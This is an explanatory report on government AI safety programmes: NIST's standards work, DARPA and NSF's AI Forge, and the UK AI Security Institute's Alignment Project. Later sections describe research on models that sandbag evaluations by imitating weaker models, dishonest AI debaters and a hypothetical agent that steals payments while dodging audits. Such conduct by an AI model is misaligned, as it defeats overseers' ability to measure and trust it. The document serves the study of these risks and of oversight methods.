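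To join the consortium, an organization sends NIST a letter describing the expertise, products, data or models it can contribute, and signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST expects to review applications about twice a year, starting in June 2026. The members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. NIST could hardly write useful guidance without such companies, because they know the systems best, but they also help to shape methods that others will use to judge their products. Public comment is the safeguard against methods that favor the companies, which is another reason to publish the comments.

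In July 2026 NIST also announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a way to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. NIST withholds the data from developers for the same reason that the center uses private benchmarks. It has long tested facial recognition this way. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they have never seen. A shared platform could also save money, because developers would not each need to build a secret test.

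### How voluntary guidance acquires force

The best-known case is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 to carry out the 2020 Act. NIST developed it over about 18 months of workshops and drafts and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, would govern the risk by naming someone responsible for the system and deciding how much error to tolerate. It would map the risk by working out whom the system affects and what could go wrong. It would measure the risk with checks such as whether the system ranks equally qualified women below men, then manage it by fixing the system, limiting its use or dropping it. In July 2024, NIST added a companion for generative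 AI that covers 12 risks, including false answers and easier access to information about weapons.

NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk in the framework, because the right limit differs between a film recommender and a medical device. This made the framework easy for companies in every industry to adopt. It also means that a company can follow every step, set itself a lenient limit and deploy a bad system.

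Although NIST's AI framework is voluntary, state lawmakers have given it legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defense if it finds and corrects its own violation and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI companion or another recognized framework. Colorado legislators wrote a similar defense into their 2024 AI law, then postponed the law's start. Montana requires operators of certain AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider NIST's framework when they write a risk policy. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans.

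These laws let states draw on technical work that few legislatures could do themselves. But because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance, NIST can change the terms of a Texas legal defense without any vote in Texas. The White House has already told NIST which subjects to remove from the main framework.

Government buyers can make guidance binding more directly. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, says federal contractors must implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, under procurement rules and the government's approval program for cloud services. It suggests that a 2026 NIST draft on securing AI data centers could become binding the same way. The FBI also expects to require NIST test results from companies bidding to supply its face and fingerprint matching software, according to Biometric Update's *FBI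 moves toward 2027 competition for biometric matching algorithms*. The center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI models during procurement.

Private standards organizations offer a slower route with wider reach, since companies in many countries follow their standards. NIST is trying to speed up this process with "zero drafts". Its staff gather views on a topic, write a full draft standard, revise it after further comments and submit it to a standards organization, which will probably change it again. The first zero draft, published in July 2026, contains templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

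Nobody has good evidence on how much NIST's voluntary guidance changes companies' behavior. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025) examines that question as part of a NIST project, and a later NIST report sketches a way to judge whether standards promote innovation and competition, reduce harm and build public trust. It is easy to count the companies that claim to follow a framework, but finding out whether they would have done the same without it requires a comparison group, a problem uplift researchers also face.

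### The cryptography precedent

NIST has been most successful at drawing outside researchers into its work in encryption. In 1997 it asked cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for the government's aging encryption standard. It accepted 15 candidates and published them, and the entrants spent the next two years attacking one another's designs at open conferences. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

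NIST ran a similar contest from 2007 for hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints of data, and another from 2016 for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The quantum contest began with 69 accepted candidates, and outsiders broke some of them very late in the process. In 2022 one researcher broke a finalist called Rainbow with a weekend of computing on a laptop, and two others broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Both breaks came before NIST had standardized the designs.

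NIST gave the entrants no grants. They competed because a winning design, or a famous attack on someone else's, could make a researcher's career. Universities, companies and science funders already paid their salaries, so the contests directed research more than they financed it.

NIST's worst failure in cryptography came from a closed process. In 2006 it published a standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG, a method that the NSA had promoted for generating the random numbers on which encryption depends. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, that anyone can look up. At each step it computes:

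output = the x-coordinate of s·Q, without its first 16 bits

next secret = the x-coordinate of s·P

Nobody knew how to work back from s·Q to s with an ordinary computer. But whoever chose the points could have set P = d·Q and kept the number d. That person could take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply each candidate point by d. For the right candidate,

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P

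which reveals the next secret number and every output after it. A comparison with the generator's next output shows which candidate is right.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. No one has publicly proved that the NSA kept d, but cryptographers had lost confidence in NIST's process as well as in the generator.

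NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, to review what had happened. In their July 2014 report, they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. They also wanted NIST to document its decisions, involve outside researchers more, and reconsider the legal and formal arrangements that tied it to the NSA.

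The advice on expertise applies to AI. NIST has again written guidance with the NSA, this time on AI incidents, and it depends on companies for much of its knowledge of frontier models. Such collaboration is sensible as long as NIST's own staff can tell when a partner is wrong. That is harder to ensure in AI because companies pay much more than NIST does.

The incident practices are unlikely to conceal anything harmful, because any engineer can read a recommendation to shut down a misbehaving agent and decide whether it makes sense. Secret test data are more like the unexplained points in Dual_EC_DRBG, because the questions could favor one company's models without outsiders knowing. NIST could let independent reviewers inspect the data in confidence, and it could publish old questions when it replaces them.

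NIST's open contests for encryption standards are harder to adapt to AI safety. A cipher is a short public algorithm that a graduate student can attack, and a successful attack is usually beyond dispute, but the strongest AI models are closed and researchers don't agree on what a safe model is. A contest could still work for narrower tools. NIST might invite teams to submit monitors that detect when an AI agent is breaking its rules, publish the monitors, and let everyone else try to get past them on open models. NIST would learn which defenses fail quickly, though the winner would not be safe in the sense that an encryption standard is.

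AI measurement methods will also need replacing much sooner than cryptographic standards. The Advanced Encryption Standard is 25 years old, while the lesson of one laboratory uplift trial changed within a year. AI has begun to shorten the schedule in cryptography too. On December 3, 2026, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its main quantum-resistant standards after reviewing Anthropic's AI-assisted research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind them. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods that quantum computers could break, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

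## AI Forge: defense, science and standards agencies funding universities together

AI Forge is an attempt to give university teams both grant money and access to companies' models. NSF grants come without model access, and the NIST center has access but makes few grants. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge with NSF on June 1, 2026, in collaboration with the NIST center, to carry out the joint program that the AI Action Plan had called for. According to DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), the agencies want AI that is more reliable when the stakes are high, understandable to its operators and secure against attack.

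### Who runs it and who pays

DARPA leads AI Forge and NSF co-leads it. Matthew Marge, DARPA's program manager, outlined the structure in an August talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026). A Governing Council under the two agencies approves projects and supplies the basic funding. Universities, companies and government bodies meet in a forum. Frontier AI companies form its scientific advisory board, and a national security board contributes military problems, uses and data. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's own website, lists 13 government sponsors, and all but NSF and the NIST center are defense or intelligence bodies.

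NSF takes part through its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, which it says exists to "advance U.S. competitiveness". The earlier Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants came from the computing directorate, which mainly supports computing research.

Riverside Research, a national security nonprofit, administers the forum. It posts the calls, passes submissions to the Governing Council and signs subcontracts with the winning universities. DARPA wants the subcontracts signed quickly. In its official notice, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked each university whether it had ever completed such a contract within 30 days of being chosen and, if not, which terms had delayed it.

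The projects, called Project Ventures, last up to a year. In its notice, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, which had to cover salaries, students, travel and university overhead. Computing is provided in addition, with no fixed limit, and the companies are to contribute some of it along with credits for using their models.

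In October 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced an agreement with NSF that lists AI Forge, at $40 million, among their first shared interests. The release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, does not give the number of years or each agency's share. The full amount would fund 26 projects at the $1.5 million cap. The $40 million is twice what NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but about 2% of the more than $2 billion that DARPA invested in AI through a campaign it began in 2018, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

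A Project Venture spends $1.5 million in one year, while NSF's larger safety grants offered the same amount over four years. A traditional defense grant described by Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, gives five universities $7.5 million over five years to combine machine learning with logical reasoning, or $1.5 million a year for the whole team. One year is long enough for postdoctoral researchers and students already working on a problem, but too short to train a new doctoral student, who usually needs five years or more.

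### Who wrote the agenda

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials, including staff from NSF and NIST. They agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA published in June in its report *AI Forge*. The report also drew on conversations with people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA did not name the companies in the report, the notice or the announcement. It also did not list universities among the workshop's participants, so the people who will do the research joined after others had chosen the questions.

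There are five challenges for each of the three areas in the Action Plan. The control challenges involve finding ways to keep an AI agent within set limits and let people correct or stop it. The adversarial robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, groups of cooperating agents, systems that keep learning after release, and better benchmarks. The interpretability challenges range from finding the internal causes of a model's decisions to judging scientific results that human experts can no longer easily check.

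DARPA promised to revise the list every six months and has already done so once. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows the new version, which has fewer challenges and an added area called assurance, about justifying trust in a system.

| Area | Challenges in the first cycle | Challenges in the second cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
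| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | None | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Revising the list of challenges often makes sense because models change several times a year, and few government programs manage it. But the list will change about twice during a one-year project, so a team that spent the summer preparing for a challenge may have to rewrite its plan for the next call. The two interpretability challenges left in the second cycle are to predict failures as they emerge and to establish what caused them. Both continue work from the first list.

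### Finding the cause of a decision

Many interpretability methods show only that some part of a network was active when the model gave its answer. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress.

Suppose a model sorts vehicles in aerial photographs into military and civilian. Researchers find one feature (a recognizable pattern of activity inside the network) that responds to camouflage paint and another that responds to dirt tracks. Military vehicles in these photographs are usually on dirt tracks, so both features tend to be active when the answer is "military". To separate them, the researchers take photographs in which both are active, switch one feature off inside the network, leave everything else alone and see how often the answer changes:

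effect of a feature = P("military" with the feature on) − P("military" with the feature off)

Suppose the model answers "military" for 90% of these photographs. Turning off the dirt-track feature lowers that share by 2 points, but turning off the camouflage feature instead lowers it by 75, so the model relies on the camouflage. Researchers can then predict a mistake nobody has seen yet, such as calling a hunter's camouflaged pickup a military vehicle, and test the prediction on new photographs. An operator who knows about this weakness can check such cases by hand.

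This follows the same logic as activation patching, the method that researchers use on NSF's shared interpretability service. DARPA is asking for it at a much larger scale, where at least two problems arise. One is redundancy. If either camouflage or a gun mount is enough for the model to answer "military", switching off one feature changes almost nothing, and someone who tests features one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would catch the error, but 10,000 features make almost 50 million pairs. At ten seconds per run, testing them all for a single photograph would take nearly 16 years.

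The other problem is that switching a feature off can put the network into a state that no real photograph would produce, so its answer may reveal little about normal use. Copying in the feature's value from another real photograph reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. DARPA also asks how a model's logic shifts during operation, which adds a further difficulty because an explanation that holds in clear weather may fail in fog.

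### Explaining a failure many steps later

Another challenge is to find the cause when an AI agent fails only after a long series of actions, and DARPA wants methods that do this without access to the model's internals.

An agent that orders spare parts for a helicopter unit might read an old email at step 12 and save an outdated part number in its notes. At step 90 it has a chance to check the number against the catalog but doesn't. The error becomes visible only at step 200, when the agent orders the wrong part.

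If investigators have saved the agent's whole situation after every step, they can restart it from any point. They need to do this many times from each point, because a model does not act the same way every time. Let f(k) be the share of restarts from just after step k that end in the wrong order. The contribution of step k is then

f(k) − f(k − 1)

and the contributions of all 200 steps add up to f(200) − f(0). The results might look like this:

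| Restart point | Restarts that end in the wrong order |
| --- | --- |
| Before step 1 | 5% |
| After step 11 | 5% |
| After step 12 | 70% |
| After step 89 | 70% |
| After step 90 | 95% |
| After step 200 | 100% |

Reading the email raised the chance of failure by 65 percentage points, and skipping the check raised it by 25. The unit now knows to delete old part lists and make the catalog check compulsory.

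Fifty restarts from each of 200 points is 10,000 restarts. At an average of about 100 further steps each, the agent would take a million actions. A binary search would need only 400 restarts. It would start at step 100, check whether most restarts fail, and keep halving the range, so eight points are enough to find where the failure rate passes 50%. This search would find the email but miss the skipped check. Fifty restarts per point also leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around a rate of 70%, so small contributions can't be distinguished from noise.

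The method would work on a closed model, since the investigators only watch what the agent does. For the same reason, it can't explain why the agent trusted the email. It also assumes that they can restore the conditions before the accident, which is easy in a simulation and often impossible elsewhere. A supplier may remember a phone call, for example, and the developer may have updated the model since. So DARPA also asks for continuous monitoring and verifiable records of what a system did. A common way to make a log hard to falsify is to include in each entry a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. Changes to old entries can then be detected, as long as someone independent keeps a copy of the latest hash.

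The two challenges require different kinds of access. Researchers can study long failures with ordinary model credits, but they need deeper access to switch off features inside a network. DARPA has promised universities frontier models and computing, but in the first cycle this meant cloud services, and teams estimated how much computing or how many model credits they would need. Unless a company agrees to provide more access, researchers looking for internal causes will probably work on open-weight models, as they could without AI Forge, but with a larger computing budget.

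### Applying for a project

DARPA's request for information drew nearly 130 university responses within three weeks, and by August the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions. In each cycle, a university may submit one abstract of at most five pages on one challenge. A selected group then presents at a Pitch Day, the Governing Council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates the subcontracts. After 12 months the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

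The limit of one abstract reduces the number of applications the agencies must review, but universities with several strong groups must choose among them. The University of Pennsylvania won two grants in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Under AI Forge's rules it could not have applied for both in the same cycle, although its researchers could have joined another university's team. The published steps also don't mention a panel of outside scientists like the one in NSF's merit review. Officials who know the military's needs can judge whether a project would be useful, but they may be less able to spot a flaw in a new interpretability method.

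Speed was part of AI Forge's appeal. The Federation of American Scientists had warned that traditional bureaucracy could leave federal work on AI assurance "perpetually behind the curve". DARPA went from its request for information to a closed first round in about two months, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. But the forum's website still showed no active projects in August. Neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced an award by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, so only the forum's design can be judged so far.

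### Does defense money fill a gap?

DARPA argues that national security needs AI that works in life-or-death situations, connects to old equipment and meets strict certification rules. Such problems bring companies no quick profit, so they get too little attention. Marge wrote on a slide, "The market will not solve this organically."

The argument is strongest where the military is almost the only customer, as with systems that keep learning in the field while an enemy feeds them false data. It is weaker for the two interpretability challenges above. A bank whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account also wants to know which step went wrong. The companies that sell agents have good reason to find out, and they employ their own interpretability researchers.

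Public money can still be worthwhile there, because all developers would share the benefits and outsiders' findings carry more weight, but those reasons would equally support doing the research in a civilian program. The defense connection adds a sponsor with money and political support at a time when NSF is short of both.

It may also put the results to use. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which shared Marge's letter to researchers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, described bringing government, academia and industry together as crucial to getting alignment research into government and military systems. If armed forces are going to use AI agents anyway, safety researchers have a strong interest in how well those agents stay under control.

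The premise behind "going to use AI anyway" also narrows the agenda to suit military aims. DARPA writes that its challenge "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A researcher can apply to make a continuously learning system safer, but a proposal to study whether the military should avoid such systems would be a poor fit. DARPA also expects the program to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, and a finding that some use is too dangerous would work against that. The agenda largely leaves out harms to ordinary users, such as a chatbot's effect on someone in a mental health crisis.

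This worry has a precedent. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct link to a military purpose. The agency that is now DARPA gave up its network of university laboratories for materials science, and NSF took them over in 1972. Basic research survived because a civilian agency was ready to fund it. NSF has not renewed its own AI safety program, so research on questions that AI Forge leaves out now has to compete for funding in NSF's general programs.

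DARPA does fund safety research by other routes. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated logical proof to make a system's conclusions easier to verify. CLARA resembles the formal methods work that NSF funded from 2023, and DARPA did not need a forum of frontier companies to start it in February 2026.

### Publication, foreign researchers and the companies

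Universities care about the right to publish, and defense money can threaten it. In its notice, DARPA asked whether they could handle classified work and controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts although it is not secret. But under the first cycle's rules, teams must do fundamental research, which a 1985 presidential directive defines as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Teams should release what they make under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software, even in a commercial product. The five-university defense grant also includes plans for open-source software, so military funding does not by itself mean secrecy.

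Restrictions are most likely on results that would help an attacker, such as an easy way to plant a backdoor in a model through its training data. Under the 1985 directive, if the government needs to control fundamental research, it should do so by classifying it. Officials can still press a team to hold back details, and a team hoping for another one-year award has a reason to agree.

Nationality is a firmer barrier. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part if the team justifies each one's participation and the government approves it before the Pitch Day stage. Even permanent residents have to file the forms. These rules matter more in AI than in many fields because American computer science departments depend heavily on foreign doctoral students. The screening may also be unreliable. *After watchdog slams understaffing,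 AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports experts' concern that an AI system misunderstanding research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgment.

The companies have influence at several points. Eight of them helped choose the questions, and frontier companies advise the forum and supply the models. DARPA told universities that once companies joined the forum, their representatives would be able to read the universities' responses to the June notice, which name key faculty members. Marge's slides mention intellectual property, early software releases and a "talent pool", apparently as what companies get in return.

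Some of this is a trade-off for access. Companies know where their models fail, and academics working alone might spend a year on a problem that a developer has already solved. Open licensing also lets rivals and critics use the results. But DARPA tells companies that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems", which includes the tests that a military buyer might one day use to accept or reject their products.

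DARPA could reduce the conflict with little effort by naming the companies, publishing their advice on the challenges, and keeping them out of decisions about which projects to choose when those projects test their own models. The Governing Council formally makes those decisions. AI Forge teams studying robustness would also benefit from a waiver of the companies' terms of service, like the one the NIST center has.

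## The UK's AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organization, had already funded a round of alignment research while US agencies were still designing AI Forge. It opened an international grant fund called the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, and announced 60 winners the following February. The institute also tests frontier models, as the NIST center does, and some of the companies whose models it tests contribute to the fund.

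### A research organization without enforcement powers

The UK government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The NIST center was given a similar new name four months later. Unlike the center, the UK institute later expanded its alignment research.

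A minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) that the institute's job was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them. It can't license a model, block a release or fine a company. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is about eight times the NIST center's $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is roughly $80 million, or £60 million.

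By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models under voluntary access agreements with the main developers, according to the annual report of DSIT, the technology department that then housed it. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in Hansard, the parliamentary record). The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A tester specifies the tasks, how the model should attempt them and how to score the results, and can then run the same test on many models. A university can use the same code to check the institute's work.

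In a 2026 study, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The NIST center estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, at the low end of the institute's range. The two bodies work together, so their methods may share weaknesses, but their similar results make a large error less likely.

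The institute's findings now reach the rest of government more directly. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute now sits beside a new AI Taskforce that directs national AI strategy. In September, Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

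On November 29 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks, and he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham has made control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, and the institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting. Few research bodies get this much attention from a head of government. The risk is that Burnham will want findings that support his position, and the institute has no statute to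 protect its independence.

The move also had practical drawbacks. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said that a reorganization of this kind takes 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random (Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*).

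Critics in Parliament want firmer powers over AI. According to Hansard, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that the institute's pre-release testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualized images. Ministers reply that other laws apply where people use AI, and that an act passed in 2026 lets them bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. Dodds has a point about the institute, because it can only advise a company to fix the problems it finds, however good its tests are.

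### Can testers catch a model that hides its abilities?

The institute's advice to ministers depends on tests of what models can do. A model could defeat these tests by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and elsewhere published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an experiment on whether evaluators would notice sandbagging.

A red team prepared five models, training some to underperform on certain kinds of task and leaving the others honest. A blue team, which did not know which were which, then tried to identify the sandbagging models. It could read the models' answers, examine their internal activations, or train the models further and see what changed.

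The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Reading the sandbagging models' answers failed because the red team had taught them to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked honest. Examining activations was more promising but still unreliable.

Extra training was better at revealing what the models could do. A single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but honest models sometimes improved too. Suppose two models each score 40% on a chemistry test, and after the extra training one scores 70% and the other 60%. The evaluator would know that both are more capable than they first appeared, but not whether either was hiding anything.

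That may be good enough for a security institute. Officials worried about chemical weapons need to know the most a model can do, whatever the reason for its first score, so testers can train it first and measure afterwards. But they need the developer's permission to train a closed model, and the institute can't require developers to give it. Five models are also too few to estimate how often detection fails. And since people planted the deception in these models, the same training might not work on a model that learned to sandbag by itself.

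### The theory behind the fund

The institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, works on harder cases, in which a model is so capable that people can't judge its work directly. One of its main subjects is debate, a method that the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose in 2018 when he was at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If one falsely claims that a 10,000-line program contains no backdoor, the other can point to the line with the backdoor, and the judge only has to check that line.

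A dishonest debater can get around this by splitting a false claim into many steps that each look fine. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In a debate between AI systems, a dishonest debater can make an argument whose conclusion is probably false, even though an honest opponent can't point to any one step that is probably wrong. In 2025 Irving and two researchers from Google DeepMind published a new form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, the honest side needs only about as much computing as the dishonest side to win.

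Results like this are far from guaranteeing that a real model is safe. At most, the theorists hope to prove that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Irving and others from the team, who have since founded the nonprofit Resolution, write that such proofs exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks. They add that debate is useless if the safe outcome exists in theory but practical training never reaches it.

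This kind of work needs mathematicians, economists and learning theorists, most of whom had never worked on AI safety. The fund was meant to recruit them, and its guidance invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" the subject.

### How the institute chose 60 projects

The Alignment Project opened with over £15 million for research on two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to build systems that do not try. Universities and nonprofit organizations in any country could apply, and some of the funders would consider companies. AI Forge restricts both applicants' nationality and the number of proposals from one university, but the Alignment Project restricted neither.

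The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants first submitted a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team could deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had a few weeks with a research sponsor, an institute staff member who helped them improve the plan and budget before they submitted a full proposal.

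Sponsors could not sit on the panel that judged the full proposals, because they might favor the teams they had helped. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), that panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decision.

The institute had used a different review procedure for its first grant program, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which paid for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other parts of society as they adopt AI. Two national research funders ran the review, which the institute describes in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

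| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Success rate | About 6.7% | About 7.5% |
| Usual maximum grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Who made the shortlist | More than 150 outside reviewers | The institute's own researchers |
| Who judged the shortlist | An outside expert panel | A panel separate from the research sponsors |
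| Who decided | The institute | A selection board |

Both success rates are far below NSF's 28% for competitive proposals in 2020. About 700 of the Alignment Project's roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants (94%) were rejected at the first stage. The institute's own alignment researchers judged that stage, so the safeguard of a separate panel covered only the 101 proposals they let through. The published timetable gave them one week for this stage, and the applications' main statements, at up to 1,200 words per application, could total close to a million words.

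A small team with a clear view of the field can probably spot a promising idea faster than 150 outsiders, most of whom would know little about alignment. But such a team may miss good ideas that do not fit its own approach, and the applicants it rejected got no feedback. The institute could check for missed ideas at low cost by having outside reviewers score a random sample of 50 rejected applications without knowing the original decision.

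The winners came from eight countries. If they shared all £27 million the fund eventually reached, the average award was £450,000, or about $600,000. NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards averaged just under $1 million, but they ran for three or four years, while the institute recommended 6 to 24 months for most Alignment Project grants. The institute had planned to tell applicants by mid-November 2025. The public announcement of the winners came three months later, less than seven months after the fund launched.

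### What grantees get besides money

Grantees can request time on Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines, including dedicated hardware for work that needs extra security, and credits to use commercial models. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic also promised computing resources. A theorist needs little of this, but a team that trains models to test a theory could spend a whole grant on computing. The credits don't let a researcher look inside a closed model, and neither do those from NSF's shared computing pilot.

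The research sponsor stays involved after the award, usually through a monthly call. For an economist who has never trained a language model, talking regularly with someone who has may be more useful than the computing resources. NSF program officers oversee many grants at once and rarely have time for such regular contact.

The terms suit large universities better than small groups. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, so the host organization must cover salaries first. An independent researcher can apply but usually needs a host to receive the money. The funding can support a doctoral student for the length of the project but not for a full four-year degree. Companies may be offered venture capital.

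Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide license that it can pass on to others. Whether a team needs approval to publish depends on the project and who funds it. A university researcher should settle this before signing, because a private funder may want more control over results than a government does.

### Three of the funded projects

The institute highlighted three projects to show the range of the first round, none of them based in the UK. Funding work abroad could be justified like any public funding of basic research, since everyone can use the results. Much of the £27 million also came from abroad.

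LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. An ordinary language model learns to imitate all its training text, whether that is an anonymous forum post or a physics textbook. Scientist AI tracks where each statement came from and how far to trust it. If a stranger online writes that a share price will double by March, the system records that a stranger made the claim. It can learn that people make such claims without learning to imitate them.

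The system also has two parts that check each other's work. One proposes hypotheses and the other tests them, and they communicate in ordinary language so people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. But there is no agreed way to measure agency, and a readable explanation can differ from the calculation that produced the answer.

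Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information. They study memory, among other subjects, because a designer can make an AI system forget things, while an employer can't do that to a person. A hypothetical example shows why this might help. An AI agent handles ten payments a day, one of which, chosen at random, is a disguised audit. The agent gains g if it steals from an ordinary payment and loses L if it steals from the audit, because its operators catch it.

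If the agent remembers its day and recognizes the audit once it is over, it can safely steal from every payment that follows, on average 4.5 of the ten. If it forgets each payment as soon as it has dealt with it, every payment has a one in ten chance of being the audit. Stealing then pays only if

0.9 × g > 0.1 × L

so a penalty more than nine times as large as the gain deters it all day. The forgetful agent is also worse at its job, since it would not notice the same invoice arriving twice. How much usefulness to give up for how much safety is the kind of question that Bergemann and Morris want to answer in general terms.

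The third project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns the training process itself. Training searches for weights that make a model's errors small. The usual methods behave like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops in some valley, and it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, had earlier developed Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball has no friction but slows down as the errors shrink. It can't get stuck in a high valley, and it spends most of its time in the lowest places. Because its path is chaotic, a known formula gives the odds of finding it in one region or another:

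P(A) / P(B) = V_A / V_B

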